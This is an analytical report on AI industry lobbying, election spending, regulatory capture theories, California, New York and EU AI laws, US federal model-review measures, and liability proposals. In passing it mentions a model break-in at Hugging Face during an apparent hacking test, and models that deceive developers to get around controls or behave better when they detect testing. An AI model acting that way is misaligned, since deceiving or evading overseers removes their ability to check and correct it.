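The best-known account of how companies shape regulation is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that companies often want regulation because a government can keep out their competitors, which companies can't do themselves. Many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline into the American market since the board's creation in 1938.

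An industry can also capture policy by keeping the rules weak. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, covers both kinds of capture. Carpenter and Moss think Stigler's account, in which incumbents obtain regulations that keep out competitors, fits the modern world less and less well, partly because fewer regulators now deal with only one industry.

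Carpenter and Moss also wanted a stricter test for capture. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* explains that most people who allege capture never try to prove that the industry caused the policy. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an accuser must show what the public interest was, that policy repeatedly moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intentionally brought this about. A rule that merely happens to suit a company would not meet this test, nor would a bad rule that legislators wrote without the company's help.

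The test is hard to apply to AI. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed to identify the public interest, and treating capture as a matter of degree. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so there is little to compare a regulator's behaviour with. If companies helped prevent such a law, this method would miss their greatest influence.

### How companies influence policy

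Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked people who had watched the process. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, mostly with Americans who worked in government, research or civil society. They approached nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewees looked at a table of possible channels of influence and picked out the ones that mattered most in AI policy:

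| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and standards people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby legislators and officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who may influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Disclose selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
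| Donations and gifts | Pay for campaigns or give favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees didn't think the industry had captured American AI policy. They were much more worried about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would shut out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

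The sample is small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience. The interviews show what well-placed people believed, not how often each channel changed a policy. They also took place before AI money entered American elections on a large scale, so donations would probably rank higher today.

Agenda-setting came first because it works before anyone drafts a bill. Interviewees said companies told lawmakers that regulation would let China win, or that lawmakers had to choose between safety and innovation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) maps similar tactics, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists "regulation stifles innovation" among the dominant messages the researchers found. Companies that favour rules also set the agenda. Some interviewees thought Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had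 in effect given legislators a model for regulation, and California and New York later copied the idea.

Former government officials bring influence to the companies they join or start. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in European law that would have exempted the company. Executives also advise governments without leaving their companies. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on the White House's AI advisory council.

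Companies' influence through expertise is harder to assess. Anyone can send written comments to a federal agency that is considering a rule, so a company could in theory overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and law.

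That is good evidence against one theory of capture, but it covers only companies' public comments. Companies can also explain their views privately. And the evidence lawmakers most need about frontier models, such as how fast AI is speeding up research, is mostly unpublished, so universities can't cite it.

### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending. Issue One counts 324 lobbyists working for six large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

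The specialist AI companies started lobbying later, and their spending is growing faster. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying nearly tripled from a year earlier to $3.53 million, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, only slightly more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

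These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying spending over half a year was less than a thousandth of the $3.8 billion in quarterly revenue it might lose from a six-week delay in training. The totals also don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)), but the disclosures don't separate money spent seeking a safety standard from money spent opposing one.

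### Two rival political funds

Election money is easier to interpret because the AI industry's donors have openly taken sides. Most of their money goes through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums in American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest AI super PAC network is Leading the Future, which favours rapid development and lighter regulation. It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave another $25 million early in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). By April, the network's total had passed $140 million.

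In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). It gave another $20 million in late July (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to an allied super PAC. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, so most of its money up to then had come from other donors (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

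The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on his race, according to Intercept figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June. Both sides spent heavily, so the result doesn't show that money beat him, but legislators considering a similar bill will have noticed that sponsoring one might draw heavy spending against them.

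Leading the Future then largely stayed out of close races in the November general election. Its biggest bet, in South Carolina, lost, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had supported (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Crypto and AI money had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result (White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Crypto supplied about two-thirds of that money, so the count is only a rough measure of how AI money fared. Still, the AI industry's donors don't seem able to choose the Congress they want.

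### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Companies' positions on particular bills are better evidence than their general calls for regulation, because they have to accept or reject a specific burden. Three proposals divided the industry most clearly.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and allowed the state to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This kind of *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law, is still the industry's main request. After the Senate vote, California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that relies mainly on disclosure.

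| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for weaker enforcement, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and said regulation should be federal |
| Ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for federal pre-emption |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it, and urged California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |

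Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company, xAI. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed state regulation before President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order in December 2025.

### The charge that warnings protect incumbents

In June 2023 Andreessen wrote an essay that divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle had coined the phrase in 1983 to explain laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers did because they sold more when legal stores were shut. Andreessen cast the heads of AI companies as bootleggers who would profit if the government licensed a few suppliers and shut out start-ups and open-weight models, whose parameters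 anyone can download, run and alter.

Yann LeCun made the same accusation later that year, naming Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The charge also comes from critics of the technology industry. Fudenberg and Koh cite both Horowitz and Cory Doctorow, a writer who has spent years attacking the power of large technology companies, among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

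The best evidence for the charge is that Altman asked the Senate to create an AI licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI had the most capable model. His request closely fits Stigler's argument that companies seek regulation to limit competition. Altman did say the rules should spare start-ups and open-source projects working at a smaller scale, but the agency would still have had power over anyone who tried to catch up with OpenAI.

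SB 1047 also gave open-weight developers good reason to worry, because it would have held them responsible for some versions of their models that other people had altered. Unlike companies that sell access to their models, these developers cannot monitor how people use them or cut users off. Even a legislator with no interest in helping OpenAI or Anthropic could have written a rule that suited their business model.

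The accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen invests in start-ups that regulation might burden, and LeCun worked at the time for Meta, which published its models. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of this kind are sincere. The accusers may still be right, but money explains their accusation about as well as it explains the warnings.

A bigger problem with the theory that AI companies are conspiring to get rules that keep out rivals is that they disagree about the rules. If OpenAI wanted a licensing requirement for this purpose, we would expect it to have kept asking for one. Instead, in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous". Alexander also pointed out that the companies' leaders were warning about AI's risks before they had any market share to protect.

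### The charge that the industry spends to prevent rules

Critics also make the opposite accusation, that companies publicly warn about AI's risks while privately working against regulation. Wei and colleagues report that many industry figures who publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. In June 2023, about a month after Altman's testimony, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk.

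Political spending supports this accusation more strongly than the first. Leading the Future had raised $140 million by April 2026 to promote light regulation, three and a half times what Anthropic had given the other side by September. The attacks on Bores punished a legislator for a safety bill. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the money is meant to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

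Defenders of pre-emption reasonably argue that fifty states could define a frontier model in fifty different ways, and that a start-up with one lawyer would find it harder than Google to comply with them all. A single federal law could also be stricter than most of the state laws it replaced. But the 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules. A company that mainly wanted uniformity would have had a reason to insist on federal rules first.

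The industry's opponents could capture a regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who are already well organised. A central AI regulator might protect these groups from competition while doing little about catastrophic risk. Similarly, the voters who opposed data centres in November did not necessarily want better alignment research.

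On the evidence so far, the second accusation describes most of the industry better than the first. It fits OpenAI's record since 2024 and the donors to Leading the Future, but it fits Anthropic poorly because the company has paid to elect supporters of regulation. The first accusation remains plausible for Anthropic, and checking it requires examining whom the company's preferred rules would hurt.

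### Who bears the cost of SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The number of chip-hours needed to reach the threshold is

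10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

and the rent comes to about $140 million. A start-up that can't afford that is outside the law. The next table assumes that compliance costs a large developer $5 million a year and a smaller frontier developer $0.5 million. All these prices, costs and revenues are illustrative.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
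| Start-up below the computing threshold | $50 million | None | 0% |
| Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | $400 million | $0.5 million | 0.13% |
| Frontier developer just above it | $600 million | $5 million | 0.83% |
| One of the largest AI companies | $60 billion | $5 million | 0.008% |

A company just above the revenue threshold pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. Critics of regulation describe this pattern, in which a fixed cost weighs most on the smallest company that has to pay it. But the $5 million cost is less than 4% of the $140 million the company would spend on computing for one training run at the law's compute threshold, so the price of computing keeps out far more competitors than SB 53 does.

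The thresholds could apply to smaller companies later. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $35 million after four years. The definition also counts computing used to modify an existing model, so it is somewhat unclear whether the law covers a small company that alters a very large open-weight model. Without $500 million in revenue, such a company would have only the lighter duties. The law does not forbid publishing a model's weights.

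SB 53 therefore does little to protect Anthropic or OpenAI from start-ups, but it could still help one large company against another. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy two years before the law passed, so it had already done much of the required work. A large rival without such a policy had to write one and then keep to it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might want its existing practices made law so that competitors had to match them.

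Anthropic could be expected to endorse SB 53 whether it feared catastrophe or wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Amodei would call that effect on rivals a race to the top, with a law requiring them to take part.

### How to tell a sincere warning from a selfish one

Let *k* be what a rule costs a company, *g* what the company gains from the rule's effect on its rivals and on its own reputation, and *v* the value it places on the added safety. It supports the rule if

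v + g > k

A company that cares only about profit will still support any rule that gains it more than it costs, so we can't infer its motives from that support. SB 53 cost Anthropic little, so its endorsement is equally weak evidence of sincerity or a plot.

A company's support for a rule is much better evidence that it is not just acting in its own interest if the rule burdens it more than its rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period before companies can use a new model to build the next is a possible example, since METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic gains a great deal from AI-assisted research. But this depends on who has to wait. A selfish leader should oppose the rule if it applies only to the company with the most capable model, because rivals could catch up, but a rule that makes every company wait equally helps to preserve the leader's advantage.

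A company's support for a bill is evidence of sincerity only if the bill also has some chance of passing. A company can improve its reputation by supporting an expensive rule that it expects Congress to ignore, and in 2026 it can safely expect this of many proposals because President Trump prefers self-policing. Anthropic's $40 million is stronger evidence than its essays because the company spent it trying to change who votes on the rules. The spending isn't conclusive, since the same candidates might also support rules that suit Anthropic commercially.

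Someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously may still oppose a particular bill because they think it useless, in which case *v* for that bill is close to zero. OpenAI's preference for federal law over SB 1047 doesn't prove that its warnings are false. Its case would be stronger if it had put comparable effort into getting a strict federal law.

The other useful test is whether a company accepts enforcement by someone it doesn't control. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is mixed. In July 2024 it asked California to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs only after legislators had largely agreed to these requests. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe safety practices in detail, and its own difficulties with thresholds two years later showed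 that this was a fair point. But a power to act only after harm has occurred is of very little use against a risk of extinction. A company that believes its own warnings should eventually accept a regulator that can stop it in time, even when the company is sure the regulator is wrong.

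## What governments have required so far

No American law on AI safety lets a regulator stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The laws that exist mostly require disclosure. When the federal government wanted two models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress had created for other purposes.

Legislatures are also slow compared with the companies. They often spend two years on a difficult subject. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they will grow about a hundredfold in that period. A 30-day review, by contrast, takes less than a third of the doubling time.

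### State and European law

Three laws matter most to the frontier companies. In the last row of this table, time is counted from November 2022, when ChatGPT brought frontier models to most lawmakers' attention.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar thresholds | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
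| Duty | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state oversight office | European Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |
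| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Months since ChatGPT | 37 | 49 | 32, or 44 for fines |

The American fines are tiny for the largest companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European maximum, about eleven days' revenue, would be a noticeable expense.

SB 53 lets California enforce a company's safety policy, but the company writes that policy and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this.

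The law's definition of a reportable incident already looks dated. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. The break-in might qualify under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But that heading excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is one.

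New York came closer to gaining the power to stop a release. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's disclosure law.

The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so a company could keep training a model it had withdrawn from Europe.

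The EU has also postponed part of the AI Act before it applied. The act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards companies needed to follow weren't ready. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the act in April 2021. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and they matter more for catastrophic risk.

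In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Trump told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones by March 11, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need Congress or the courts to override it.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

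Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that by May 2026 his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had withheld it from the public, had prompted the change.

The resulting order nearly failed. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Opponents said the order would slow American companies in the race with China, and some feared that voluntary review would become a licensing system. Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a version that gave the government less time with each model than the draft's 90 days.

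Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which companies give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that it couldn't lawfully have done so, because it cites no statute that would authorize licensing and Congress hadn't passed a new one. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains most of the parts of a workable system but faults it for making none of them mandatory.

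The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. It doesn't cover open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it doesn't apply to advanced Chinese models that anyone can download. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still asking to see it in October. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

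Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the hacking skills that worry the government would help hackers. But that doesn't explain hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review takes, or whether a company can appeal.

### The June withdrawals

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can't easily comply any other way. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

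Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that federal officials had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such interventions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

| | Executive order | Anthropic withdrawal | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
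| Trigger | A "covered frontier model", not publicly defined | Apparently, a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards | Not public |
| Duty | Offer access for up to 30 days before release | Stop foreign use | Release first to vetted organisations |
| Enforcer | Group led by the National Security Agency | Commerce Department | Federal officials |
| Penalty | None stated | Fines and prison under export law | None stated |
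| Time from problem to rule | About two months from Mythos Preview | A few weeks at most | Before general release |

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, that all this amounts to a licensing system in practice. Two months earlier, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* had called the framework "voluntary" in name only. A company may legally refuse to show the government its model, but it has now seen the government take a rival's best products off the market.

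The potential loss of revenue is much larger than any state fine. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. If the two models brought in only a tenth of that (an illustrative figure), losing them for 19 days cost about $240 million, or 240 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Most companies would wait 30 days to avoid risking such a loss.

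The government may have improvised its two interventions in one month, and they don't prove that a permanent system exists. The secrecy makes this hard to settle, because outsiders can't tell whether the government has since delayed or changed other releases.

The June directive shows that a government can move as fast as the technology. An official with broad discretion can act on the first alarming report, without having to define what makes a model too dangerous, which Anthropic had tried and failed to do for biological weapons. But without a definition, a company doesn't know what to fix, a court has no standard to apply, and the public can't tell whether a decision was motivated by safety or by a grudge.

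The administration may have made the June decision out of a grudge against Anthropic, which it had already punished for limiting the Pentagon's use of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and says the company's history with the government makes the motive hard to judge. A report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, apparently prompted the decision. If such reports can lead to a ban, people who find weaknesses in models may hesitate to report them.

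Discretion also lets officials do nothing. And the framework applies only to releases, so it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in.

One remedy may be to let officials act quickly but require them to give written reasons, meet a deadline and defend the decision promptly before a judge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) similarly concludes from free-speech law that any licensing system should include the First Amendment's protections, even though nobody knows whether courts will treat a model's weights as speech. According to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, open-weight models are even harder to regulate because recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to act.

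### Testing models like aircraft

In the same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government legal power to block models. He had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He now thinks Mythos Preview has made this clear for cyberattacks, and that biological risks and loss of control may follow soon.

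His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Under his proposal:

1. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
2. The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
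3. The government could block or reverse a model's deployment if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
4. Companies would have to protect their weights, test their own security and promptly report incidents in the four areas.

This goes well beyond what Anthropic accepted for SB 1047 in 2024. It could also burden Anthropic more than SB 53 did, since a regulator could block its most valuable products, though that probably won't happen while the president opposes regulation.

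The comparison with aircraft is weakest on testing. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, and they agree on how much load it should bear. Nobody has an equivalent standard for loss of control over AI, and a model, unlike a wing, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A regulator might therefore have clear grounds to block a model that helps people make weapons, but have to guess about one that could be hiding its aims. The FAA also takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, whereas an AI regulator would have to decide within weeks.

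Aviation also shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The agency grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. Amodei's third-party testers would need to be more independent than Boeing's staff were.

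Amodei's proposal also concerns deployment, and it is unclear whether that would include a model a company uses only for its own research. Automated research happens mostly inside the company, so a law that ignored internal use would miss much of the fourth danger on his list. He expects that stricter rules may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes.

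### Would new rules make things worse?

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government can test models without a new law. Anthropic and OpenAI already submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and other leading companies have agreed to do the same. The institute suggests that companies could show the center any model with important new abilities a few weeks before release. It warns that a legal power to block releases would eventually become a political weapon.

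Anthropic's experience in June is a good example of what the institute fears, but the government found a way to block models without any such law. Anthropic therefore had none of the protections a well-written statute could have provided. This weakens the case for leaving things as they are, though a bad statute could still make abuse easier.

Others worry that lawmakers will write today's mistakes into law. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, wants laws to require evidence on whether they work and to include sunset clauses, so that they expire unless legislators renew them. He also reports that start-ups dispute that the $500 million revenue threshold spares them the burden.

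Amodei shares the worry about mistakes, which he says Anthropic has seen repeatedly under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He says a fixed list of requirements could easily lead staff to spend 95% of their compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A legislature can't rewrite a statute in a month, as a company can with its own policy. SB 53's definition of an incident and the EU's postponed duties both support this objection.

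The objection applies much more strongly to detailed instructions than to a duty to submit to testing, because an agency can change its tests without asking the legislature. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. Sunset clauses would help remove bad rules, but they would also give companies a regular chance to block the renewal of good ones.

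### Liability and insurance

People who think existing law is enough point out that courts already make careless companies pay for the harm they cause. Lawmakers don't need to predict how an AI system will fail, because a judge can examine the failure afterwards. Expecting to pay should make companies careful beforehand, and they know more about their models than any regulator does.

Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion, like Anthropic, runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $13 billion a year, and it has a financial reason to care about only 13% of the harm. Liability also gives it no reason to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone, since no one would be left to sue.

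Mandatory insurance can fill part of the gap. A company worth $5 billion that might cause $50 billion in damage can lose at most $5 billion, so it would normally have a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the damage. If the law required $50 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the company's premiums would reflect all of it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company and charge it less for better safeguards. For the $10 trillion catastrophe, though, the same policy would raise the covered share only from 13% to 13.5%.

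The nuclear industry has worked this way since 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor owners must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion and gives them another reason to watch each other. But Congress also capped the industry's liability because insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Insurers would find AI premiums even harder to calculate, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to base them on.

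In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes to make companies account for uninsurable risks by having courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, but under this rule it might have been very expensive for OpenAI. Juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of ten or more. Still, companies would have a reason to avoid near misses, which they lack under ordinary liability.

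Insurance and liability could help manage cyberattacks and other harms that society can survive and whose damage a court can measure. They can't replace the power to stop a company before it causes an irreversible catastrophe.

### Asking a court to stop the companies

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. The complaint cites warnings from the companies' own leaders.

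It looks unfair for a business to sell a product that it admits might kill everyone. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the injury hasn't happened yet. A judge may also hesitate to use a general consumer law to halt a whole industry when the legislature considered the same danger and chose to require disclosure.

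The lawsuit also discourages executives from speaking honestly. If their warnings become evidence against the companies, company lawyers will advise silence, and the public will lose one of its few sources of information about the risk. A court could reduce this problem by relying on incidents and internal records instead of speeches.

Florida is seeking a narrower restriction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A judge may find this easier to grant because OpenAI could meet the condition.

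### Congress

On September 29, 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill mandating safety reviews. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Frontier companies would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

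Senator Ted Cruz objected to Warner's request, and one objection is enough to block such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, so the result doesn't show how many senators would have supported it. The bill didn't have a number yet, so Warner can't have expected it to pass easily.

Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing variety of state laws. After what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, his objection about authority deserves a serious answer. Amodei had asked for similar protection against arbitrary decisions, so a compromise on that point seems possible.

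Other proposals had also stalled:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before Cruz's objection. Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) says it would make developers submit information to the Energy Department before deployment.
- Warner's own earlier bill, from July 2026, would have given the National Security Agency 21 days with each new model. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists fines of at least $100,000 a day, which Anthropic earns in under a minute.
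- In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft in June that would require outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
- Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, failed to get unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act in September, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported.

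Cruz was also negotiating a bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would create a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Those talks had stalled too by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

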